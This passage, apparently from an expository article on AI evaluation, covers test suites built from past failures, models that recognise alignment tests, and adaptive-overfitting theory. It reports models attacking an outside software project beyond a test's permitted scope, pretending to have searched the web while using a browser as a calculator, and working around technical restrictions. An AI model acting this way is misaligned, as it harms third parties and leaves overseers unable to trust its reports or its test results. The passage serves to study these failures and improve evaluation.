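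| Test recognition | Fewer failures | Fewer if they also look like a test | Little change |

To make fresh items the same way, the team draws 10,000 new prompts, runs the source model on them and keeps its failures. It then runs the updated version on these new items. If the updated version hasn't learned the old items, it should fail about 11% of the new ones too. If it fails 25%, only 8 points of the 22-point improvement carry over to new prompts, and the other 14 are specific to the old ones. The team needs access to the source model for this, because collecting the updated version's failures instead would produce a different kind of set, and the score wouldn't be comparable with the score on the old items.

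Fresh items that look as much like a test as the old ones won't reveal that a model recognises tests. Fresh items also won't distinguish a general improvement from a patch that covers everything the generator produces. The team needs a different test of the same underlying behaviour to check for either problem.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of comparison, made at Anthropic. The tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered this only to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Using almost three times as much of this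 data lowered it to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues report that training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, although the problem looks nearly solved on the original test. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Another dataset, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, generalised better. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model had the best overall misbehaviour score on the audits. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't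 about blackmail.

Leaked test items can't explain these results, because the models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios. The models may have recognized that they were being tested, which is harder to rule out because the audits are also tests. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Anthropic designed both the dilemmas and the audits.

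Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

### When newer models suspect a test

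Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, during a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

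In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether other models would do the same. They wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model works on a security challenge and could attack an outsider to solve it. The table shows how often each model attempted the last step of such an attack, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning for holding back.

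| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
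| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The figure fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the three newer Claude models, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the drop to better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. The newer models' stated reasons don't show whether alignment improved, because a model that suspected someone was checking whether it respects limits would the call the attack out of scope, just as a model that does respect them would.

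Comparing runs with and without stated suspicion of a test would help only partly, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time, though the question may have prompted some of those answers.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them more freely than it would attack real ones. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack a real target, though the attacks still broke the rules of the task.

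The researchers also replayed the original incident with simulated tools, starting just before the attack with a summary of Mythos 5's work. They varied how clearly the summary indicated that the maintainer was a real person. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the other six models tested, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, often attacked even in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers think Opus 5.5 may have done better partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

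Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much worse in the replay than in the new scenarios. One possible reason is that the replay gives the model an attack that Mythos 5 has already planned, while in the new scenarios the model has to plan its own. A newer model that does well in new scenarios may still handle the original case badly.

Many tests are easy for a model to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which GPT-5.2 was given records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but new items in the same format would probably still look like tests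 to the model.

### Failures the old suite doesn't contain

An old suite's failure rate can also fall when the base failure rate stays the same or rises. Suppose the update fixes the 100 hardest prompts in the 10,000-prompt example, cutting their failure probability from 0.9 to 0.01, but breaks 100 easy prompts, raising theirs from 0.01 to 0.9. The base failure rate is still 3.6%. But the suite contains about 90 of the fixed prompts and only one of the newly broken ones, so its failure rate falls from 33% to 11%. If the update broke 200 easy prompts instead of 100, the base failure rate would rise to 4.5%, and the suite's failure rate would still be 11%.

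OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and describe it as the only significant new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic across the releases they studied. A suite made only from earlier models' failures would have had no items that tested for it.

More capable models may also fail in ways that earlier ones couldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. The company saw it during limited internal use and then paused access to the model.

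The UK results are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 never attempted the last step of an attack, mainly because of practical obstacles. The rate of attempts rose to 7% and then 32% in the next two OpenAI models tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may partly explain the rise. If a failure rate is low because the model lacks some ability, it may rise with the next update.

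OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests and reports that improving on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This is more encouraging than Anthropic's experience with training on test-like dilemmas. However, OpenAI gives no figures, and it also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and added monitoring that could pause the model's work. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

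### Tests that depend on what one model can't do

After an update, a suite can stop measuring what its builder intended. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested tools that translate a language model's activations into plain English. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a text. Some of the tests check whether these descriptions reveal things the model has picked up but can't or won't report when asked. The examples are the age of a blog's author, the period when a book was written and the native language of an essay's writer.

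The researchers built these tests around Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They prompted it for each fact with 32 phrasings, and for almost every phrasing its answers were more accurate when based on descriptions of its activations than when based on the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that was missing from its answers based on the text.

Claude Opus 4.8 is much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. If somebody used the same tests on descriptions of Opus 4.8's activations, a high score would be poor evidence that the tool had uncovered hidden knowledge, because Opus 4.8 could often have given the answer directly.

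Another of their tests uses only scenarios in which Qwen3-8B made up a result and didn't admit it. The tool passes if its description shows that the model knew it was being untruthful. A new model that never makes up results would give the tool nothing to detect. Bazzani and Mossing recommend checking whether the original conditions hold for each new model and, if they don't, choosing facts or scenarios that suit that model.

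### Predicting the next model from old failures or ordinary use

Developers also replace tests that have become too easy. In the GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI notes that its recent models were almost perfect on its standard set of requests for disallowed content, so the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes. It introduced a harder set based on real conversations.

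OpenAI built this harder set from existing models' failures. In the system card for GPT-5.4, it warns that error rates on the set "are not representative of average production traffic", and it repeats the warning for GPT-5.5 Instant. If a model were tested on the old set and its successor on the new one, the failure rate could rise sharply even if the two models behaved identically.

Old failures might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, even if the absolute rates are wrong. Williams and colleagues tested this by comparing OpenAI's set of difficult conversations with a method based on ordinary use. For the latter, the new model rewrote the last reply in each of a random sample of recent conversations, as in OpenAI's estimate for GPT-5.5, and a grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations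 with the new model the same way to check the predictions.

For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the set of old failures predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for the sample of ordinary conversations. The old failures covered only nine kinds of misbehaviour over a handful of releases, so these percentages come from a few dozen cases at most.

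Test recognition probably isn't the main reason for the poor result, because the difficult prompts also came from real conversations. OpenAI says in its summary of the research that traditional tests favour contexts where misbehaviour has occurred before, which may make them less informative about the full range of use. The suite in the 10,000-prompt example has this problem because it included most of the prompts the update fixed and almost none of those it broke.

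The method based on ordinary use did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it predicted rates better than the old failures did on six of the nine kinds of misbehaviour that both covered, but overall it did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Many rates had barely changed. It beat that assumption on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

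Its largest error was on calculator hacking, which it predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. A smaller source of error was that the sampled conversations were with an older model. They estimate that with a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

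Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's private logs, so the study also used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error in the predicted rates rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on it were still right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, so outsiders can get some useful information from public conversations.

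A failure that occurs once in 10 million ordinary conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million, and a failure that depends on a new ability may not appear in old conversations at all. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to use tests aimed at rare and severe failures.

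## How many adaptive queries a fixed test set can answer

Even a random sample of ordinary questions gives misleading scores if a team reuses it too often. Suppose the medicine team keeps a random sample of logged questions as a permanent test set, scores every new version of the chatbot on it, and keeps only the changes that lower the measured failure rate. After a few hundred versions, the measured rate will be lower than the true one. This is the older kind of adaptive overfitting, in which people choose among models instead of test items.

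### The query game

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe the problem as a game between an analyst and a mechanism, which is whatever stands between the analyst and the data:

1. The mechanism receives a hidden sample of *n* points, drawn independently from a population.
2. The analyst submits a statistical query, a function *q* that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible point.
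3. The mechanism returns an estimate of the average of *q* over the whole population.
4. The analyst reads the answer and chooses the next query, up to a total of *k* queries.

The mechanism succeeds if all *k* answers are within α of the corresponding population averages. It may fail with probability at most β.

For the medicine team, a point is a question, and *q* is 1 if a given version of the chatbot fails it and 0 otherwise. The population average of *q* is then that version's base failure rate. The simplest mechanism is an ordinary leaderboard, which returns the average over the sample. The theory's guarantees hold however the analyst picks queries, so they cover an adversary who is trying to overfit as well as a team that does so by accident.

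### Queries fixed in advance

Sample averages work very well if the analyst writes down all *k* queries before anyone draws the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. For a single query, the chance of an error larger than α is at most

2 exp(−2α²*n*).

The chance that at least one of *k* queries goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2*k* exp(−2α²*n*). Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives

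*n* = ln(2*k*/β) / (2α²).

With 10,000 queries and α = β = 0.05, the logarithm is 12.9 and *n* is about 2,600. One query would require about 740 points and a million queries about 3,500, so a millionfold increase in queries raises the required test set size less than fivefold.

The first step of this derivation fails when queries depend on earlier answers. Hoeffding's inequality requires a *q* that does not depend on the sample, so that its values at the *n* points are independent draws with the right average. An analyst who has seen some answers knows something about the sample and can choose a *q* because it does well on those points, which biases its average over the sample.

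We can repair the proof by applying the inequality to every query the analyst might have asked. Suppose each answer is yes or no, and the analyst follows a fixed strategy. Then there is one possible first query, two possible second queries, four possible third queries, and fewer than 2^*k* in all. The strategy determines all these queries before anyone draws the sample, so the inequality holds for each one. But the formula now contains the logarithm of 2^*k*, which grows in proportion to *k*. For 10,000 queries, the requirement rises from 2,600 points to about 1.4 million.

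More detailed answers create more branches. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) points out that two queries are enough for unlimited error if answers have infinite precision, because the first answer could encode the entire sample. Using new points for every query would avoid the problem, but 10,000 queries at 2,600 points each would take 26 million points.

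### The majority-vote attack

A simple attack shows that the large increase isn't just the result of a crude proof. Take a test set of 10,000 points with yes-or-no labels, and an analyst who knows nothing about the labels:

1. The analyst submits 400 classifiers that answer at random, and records their scores.
2. For each classifier that scored below one half, the analyst reverses all its answers.
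3. The analyst submits a final classifier that gives the majority answer of the 400 at every point.

The final classifier scores about 56% on the reused test set but 50% on fresh data, because it is still a combination of random guesses.

The random classifiers' scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A classifier that scored 49.4% scores 50.6% once the analyst reverses it. After step 2, the average score is about 50.4%, because the average distance from the middle of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. On any one test point, we therefore expect about 201.6 of the 400 votes to be right, with a standard deviation of 10, which gives the majority a 56.3% chance of being right. A score of 56.3% on 10,000 points is more than 12 standard errors above chance, which would be overwhelming evidence of skill under an ordinary significance test.

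While *k* is much smaller than *n*, the gain is close to √(*k*/*n*)/π. More queries against the same 10,000 points give:

| Random classifiers submitted | Score on the reused test set | Score on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 56.3% | 50% |
| 2,500 | 65.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | 50% |

To keep the overfitting constant, the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of queries. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proves the same √(*k*/*n*) scale for a version that discards the worse half of the classifiers instead of reversing them. That version would score about 54.5% with 400 classifiers. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls it "overfitting by ensembling". The tree argument gives a limit of the same order, apart from logarithmic factors, so no strategy can do much better against a mechanism that returns rounded averages.

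The attack is barely adaptive, because the analyst could have chosen all 400 random classifiers in advance and only the last query depends on earlier answers.

Dwork and colleagues describe an ordinary analysis with the same flaw as submitting random classifiers to a leaderboard. An analyst measures *d* attributes in a sample of *n* points, notes whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, and combines the attributes into one index using those signs. If the attributes are pure noise, the true average of the index is zero. Its expected average in the sample is √(2/π) × √(*d*/*n*), which is 0.16 standard deviations for 400 attributes and 10,000 points.

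Overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that with *m* labels, an analyst with no prior knowledge needs at least about *m* times as many queries to get the same gain, as long as *k* is not too large. They also tried to overfit ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 labels, on a test set of 50,000 images. They used the predictions of a model that was already about 75% accurate to narrow down the likely labels. Their best attack gained about 3 percentage points from 5,000 queries. With the same number of queries and test points, the majority vote would gain about 10 points on yes-or-no labels, though the comparison is loose because the two attacks start from very different accuracies.

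### Thresholdout

In a second paper, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, present a mechanism called Thresholdout. The analyst has a training set to study freely and a holdout that only the mechanism can read. The mechanism has a threshold *T*, a noise level σ and a budget *B*. It handles each query as follows:

1. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
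2. Calculate the query's average on the training set and on the holdout.
3. Add two random amounts to *T*. One is new for every query, and the other stays the same until step 5 next applies.
4. If the two averages differ by no more than this noisy threshold, return the training average.
5. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus some new noise, reduce the budget by one and redraw the longer-lasting noise on the threshold.

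Step 4 returns the training average, which the analyst could have calculated without help, so they learn only one bit of information, that the holdout average is close to it. Without the noise in step 3, an analyst could submit slightly altered queries until the response switched from step 4 to step 5, and so locate the holdout average precisely. Step 5 reveals more because its answer is calculated from the holdout, so the mechanism adds noise to that answer and the budget limits how often step 5 can run.

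In this example, an analyst tries the majority-vote attack against Thresholdout. The training set and holdout have 10,000 points each, and *T* is 4 percentage points. A random classifier's scores on the two sets typically differ by about 0.7 points, so Thresholdout returns the training score nearly every time, and the analyst reverses classifiers according to their training scores. The final majority scores 56% on the training set but only about 50% on the holdout. This gap exceeds *T*, so Thresholdout reports a score close to 50%.

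This method reduces accuracy, because when the two averages are within the threshold *T*, the answer can be wrong by roughly *T* even if the analyst has not overfit.

Dwork and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data in which the attributes had no relationship to the labels. They generated 20,000 points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst calculated each attribute's correlation with the label in both sets and kept the attribute if the two correlations had the same sign and each was at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then built a classifier from the 500 kept attributes with the strongest training correlations, combining them according to the signs of those correlations.

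This classifier scored over 63% on both sets, though no classifier can do better than 50% on fresh data. The agreement between the two sets is not evidence of real accuracy, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes. Chance alone explains the result, since about 5% of random attributes, or 500 of the 10,000, should pass both checks. With 500 attributes, the calculation used for the majority vote gives a predicted score of 63.3%.

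When the analyst queried the holdout through Thresholdout instead, with *T* at 0.04, the classifier barely overfitted to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. In another version of the experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the noise had not hidden the pattern.

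The proved guarantee lets the number of queries grow exponentially with the holdout size *n*, provided that fewer than roughly *n*² of them overfit the training set. But the constants in the proof are huge. For 10,000 queries, a budget of 100 and α = β = 0.05, the theorem requires about 835 million holdout points, over 30 times as many as using new points for every query. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and they chose much less cautious ones for their experiment, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The experiment is still evidence that Thresholdout stops one natural kind of overfitting.

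### What differential privacy contributes

The proof relies on differential privacy, a definition researchers developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one data point changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. For ε = 0.05, that is at most about 5%. A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, lets the probability differ by a small additional amount δ.

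Privacy limits overfitting because a private procedure can't depend much on any single point. If we replaced one point in the sample with a new draw from the population and repeated the whole interaction, the probability that the analyst eventually asks any given query would change by at most a factor of *e*^ε. The expected value of the analyst's query at the original point is therefore at most *e*^ε times its expected value at a point that played no part in the analysis. Since the values lie between 0 and 1, the sample average exceeds the population average by at most *e*^ε − 1 in expectation, which is about ε when ε is small.

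Dwork and colleagues say some experts already knew this result about expectations. Their own theorem shows that large errors are also rare, which matters when one mechanism must answer thousands of queries correctly.

Two other properties make the definition useful for adaptive analysis. First, anything an analyst calculates from private answers is also private, including the choice of the next query, so the proof doesn't depend on how the analyst chooses queries. Second, the privacy losses add up predictably, so a sequence of *k* steps, each ε-private, is *k*ε-private as a whole. Under the looser definition, the total loss grows only in proportion to √*k* when ε is small.

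The simplest private mechanism adds noise to every average. Suppose it adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points to the scores of the 400 random classifiers. Without the noise, the scores differ by much less than that, so the analyst can hardly tell which classifiers did better than 50%. The final majority now scores about 51% on the test set instead of 56%, and the analyst would need about 37 times as many queries to get back to 56%. Honest users also get scores that are typically a few points off.

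### Answering only when a submission clearly wins

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, relies on the fact that a competition requires an accurate score only for the best submission. It stores the lowest error rate published so far and a step size η. If a new submission's error rate on the test set is lower by more than η, the Ladder publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old rate, and the entrant learns only that the submission didn't beat that rate by more than η.

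This keeps the tree of possible queries small. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η at most 1/η times, so nearly every answer repeats the one before, and a short list of improvements describes the whole history. For 10,000 submissions and a step of 0.025, Blum and Hardt's formula gives about 870 bits to identify any position in the tree, compared with 10,000 bits for 10,000 free yes-or-no answers. About 480,000 test points are enough to keep the published best score within 0.05 of the truth, with β again at 0.05. In general, the error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), so the number of submissions affects this bound only through its logarithm.

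The majority-vote attack fails because new records quickly become rare. In a random sequence of 400 different scores, we expect only six or seven to beat all earlier scores, even with no minimum step. The analyst learns only that the others weren't records.

Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that publishes a new score only if it improves on the previous best submission by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. They attacked it on a simulated leaderboard of 4,000 labels. A standard leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's bias was no larger than expected from the best of the same number of random guesses. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle machine learning competition, and the ranking hardly changed. The replay matters because a mechanism that resisted attacks by hiding useful scores would not help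 honest entrants much.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may help explain why reusing a test set sometimes does little harm. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the old one follows nearly the same rule without special software.

The protection weakens if one entrant opens several accounts, each with its own Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set then needs about *M*/ε³ points, where *M* is the number of accounts and ε is now the permitted error. Blum and Hardt had already described a stricter design with one Ladder per rank instead of one per team.

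Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, go further and return only "true" or "false" for each hypothesis. If a scientist stops at the first hypothesis that passes, every earlier answer is "false", so the tree has a single path. In principle, the scientist could have written the whole list in advance by assuming each hypothesis would fail. The formula for fixed queries therefore applies, and 2,600 points are again enough for 10,000 hypotheses. If the scientist continues until ten have passed, about 21,000 points are enough.

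Nakkiran and Błasiok stress that the method suits a search for a few true findings. It doesn't measure the size of an effect or a model's failure rate, and they recommend keeping another holdout for that.

### Bounds for answering every query

The Ladder and the Generic Holdout avoid the hardest part of the original game, which is answering all *k* queries to within α. The following bounds apply to the original game. They omit constant factors and logarithms, so they show how the required number of test points grows but not how many to collect.

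Returning plain averages takes about *k*/α² points, which comes from setting the √(*k*/*n*) error of the majority-vote attack equal to α and solving for *n*. Adding noise to the averages reduces this to about √*k*/α². A mechanism that answers *k* queries with a total privacy level of ε has to add noise of about √*k*/(*n*ε) to each answer. For sample averages to stay within α of population averages, ε can't be much larger than α. For the noise to stay below α as well, *n* has to be at least about √*k*/α². Dwork and colleagues' first analysis gave the slightly worse √*k*/α^2.5, which Bassily and colleagues improved to √*k*/α² in 2016.

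Lower bounds show that no mechanism can do much better as *k* grows. In 2014, Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman published one such bound, and Thomas Steinke and Ullman published another in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. Together, the two bounds imply that a mechanism needs at least about √*k*/α points to answer *k* queries, and 1/α² points to answer even one. At a fixed α, a sample of *n* points can therefore answer at most about *n*² adaptive queries.

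The proofs use an attack in which every point in the population has its own secret key. The analyst encrypts each query so that the mechanism can read the query's values only at the points in its sample, whose keys it holds. The mechanism therefore can't work out the population average from the query itself. Its answers gradually reveal which points are in the sample, and the analyst uses this to build a query that overfits.

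A development team is unlikely to do anything like this attack, which also seems unfair because it gives the analyst secret knowledge of the population. But Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that later researchers proved a similar *n*² limit for attackers without such knowledge.

The limit doesn't apply if the set of possible points is known and small enough. A mechanism can then answer exponentially many queries by maintaining an estimate of the whole population, but its running time grows with the number of possible points. This is feasible for records of 20 yes-or-no answers, which have about a million possible values, but infeasible for free-text questions.

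For about ten years, the best mechanism needed √*k*/α² points, while the lower bound was √*k*/α + 1/α². In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues closed this gap, up to logarithmic factors, by proving in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* that √*k*/α + 1/α² points are enough. They verified their results in Lean, a program for checking proofs.

Earlier mechanisms kept their answers close to the plain sample average, so they needed enough privacy to keep that average accurate. Gribelyuk and colleagues realised that the answers don't have to be close to it. They showed that after a sufficiently private interaction, some set of nearly equal weights on the sample points gives accurate averages for all the queries at once. The mechanism doesn't know these weights, but it can move towards them:

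1. It answers a query with a weighted average of one block of the sample.
2. It checks this answer against another block.
3. If the two disagree by too much, it changes the weights. When the answer was too low, for example, it gives more weight to the points where the query has high values.
4. It keeps the new weights for later queries.

Each correction brings the weights measurably closer to the good ones, so the number of corrections is limited. A single checking block would need too many points, because every correction reveals something about that block. Gribelyuk and colleagues therefore arrange the blocks in a hierarchy in which each block checks the one below. Higher blocks need stronger privacy but take part in fewer corrections, and the two effects balance.

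The results compare as follows for 10,000 queries and α = 0.05:

| Mechanism or limit | Growth of the sample size | Value without constants or logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | *k*/α² | 4,000,000 |
| Noise on each answer (2015–2016) | √*k*/α² | 40,000 |
| Gribelyuk and colleagues (2026) | √*k*/α + 1/α² | 2,400 |
| Lower bound | √*k*/α + 1/α² | 2,400 |

With a tolerance of 0.01 and 10,000 queries, both terms of the new bound equal 10,000. A single query already needs about 10,000 points on this scale, so 10,000 adaptive queries need little more data than one. These figures omit factors that matter in practice. The theorem multiplies the bound by an unspecified power of a logarithm that is about 16 for the settings in the table, with β at 0.05. A team that collected 2,400 points would therefore have no guarantee, and the mechanism is still untested as a practical tool.

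### Rounds of adaptivity

These bounds allow every query to depend on all earlier answers, but many analyses adapt only a few times. A *round* is a batch of queries that the analyst chooses before seeing any answers from that batch. The majority-vote attack has two rounds, the first with 400 random classifiers and the second with their majority vote. Liu and colleagues emphasise how much the second round can increase the error. Plain averages have an error of order √(log *k*/*n*) with one round, but it can reach √(*k*/*n*) with two. Further rounds don't increase this worst-case error.

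If the analyst knows where each round begins, an easy solution is to split the test set into one part per round and never reuse a part in a later round. The queries in each round then can't depend on the part they are about to use, so the formula for fixed queries applies. With α = β = 0.05, 10,000 queries need about 5,200 points if they are split over two rounds and about 26,000 over ten. In general, *r* rounds need about *r*/α² points, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so splitting is practical for a few rounds but needs far more data for hundreds.

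EffectiveRounds, a mechanism in Dwork and colleagues' first paper, works without being told where the rounds begin. It answers queries from one part of the data and uses a separate sample to check for overfitting, much as Thresholdout does. When the check detects overfitting, the mechanism discards the current part and moves to the next. An analyst who adapts often without overfitting therefore uses up very little data.

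Liu and colleagues ran two analyses that show the trade-off. In the first, 400 queries measured the correlation of 400 attributes with a label, and one last query depended on all the results. Splitting the data gave the lowest error on that last query. The second analysis had 400 rounds, and adding noise to the answers reduced the error. They also wrote a program, AdaptFun, that reads the code of an analysis and calculates an upper limit on its number of rounds. It can't help when a person makes the adaptive choice outside the code, as when a developer looks at a score and decides what to try next.

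### Mechanisms without randomness

Thresholdout uses random noise, and so do all the mechanisms we have just compared for answering every query, except plain averages and data splitting. Cohen and colleagues asked whether this randomness is necessary, and in July 2026 they proved that deterministic mechanisms fail after roughly *n* queries in two special settings. A revised version of their paper removes those restrictions, using a proof they obtained with ChatGPT. Randomised mechanisms can answer about *n*² queries.

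Because the mechanism has no randomness, an analyst with unlimited computing power can calculate its answer to any query for every possible sample. To carry out the attack, the analyst asks a query whose answer would differ between possible samples, then rules out every sample that doesn't fit the reply.

Such a query always exists if the mechanism is accurate. The proof uses a series of queries. The first is 0 at nearly every point, and each later query changes one more point to 1, until the last is 1 everywhere. The mechanism's answers must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1. In the simplest version of the proof, the mechanism's answer depends only on the query's values at its own sample points, so each step can change the answer only for samples that contain the changed point. The answers for all possible samples therefore can't switch from low to high at the same step, so they must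 disagree on some query in the series.

Each such query eliminates at least a tenth of the remaining candidate samples. Eventually the analyst knows the sample and can ask a query that is 1 on exactly those points and 0 elsewhere. This query averages 1 on the sample but much less on the population.

"Roughly *n*" again leaves out a constant and a logarithm. In Cohen and colleagues' construction, the elimination could take about 1.2 million queries for a sample of 10,000 points, compared with 100 million for *n*². Adding a little randomness helps only slightly, because a mechanism with *b* random bits fails after roughly *n* + *b* queries.

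The Ladder is deterministic too, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because it doesn't accurately score submissions that fail to improve on the best one so far. The theorem also requires an analyst with unlimited computing power. If the analyst has realistic computing power, a deterministic mechanism can answer about *n*² queries under a standard cryptographic assumption. It does this by extracting a few random bits from the sample and stretching them into noise that looks random.

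## How much test-set reuse has overfitted in practice

The bounds in the last section cover the worst case, in which an analyst uses every score to overfit, but most people who reuse a test set are trying to build a better model. By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same few test sets for almost ten years, and two large studies measured how much this had inflated the scores. Both found far less overfitting than the worst case allows.

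### New images for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object. They drew fresh images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and kept 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran classifiers from about a decade of research on the old and new images. These are some of the results:

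| Benchmark and model | Old images | New images | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original leader | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet, original leader | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on new CIFAR-10 images and by roughly 11 to 14 on new ImageNet images, but the order of the models hardly changed. The newest models generally lost less than older ones. If years of tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their developers had seen the most earlier scores. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test images went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images.

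Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They recorded the share of online workers who picked each candidate ImageNet image as an example of its label, and used these shares to build three test sets from the same pool. In the set closest to the original, the average share was 73%, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original images. Models scored 3.2 points lower on the set with an average share of 85%, and 2.1 points higher on the set with an average share of 93%. The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand. Small differences in how people choose images can therefore account for the whole drop.

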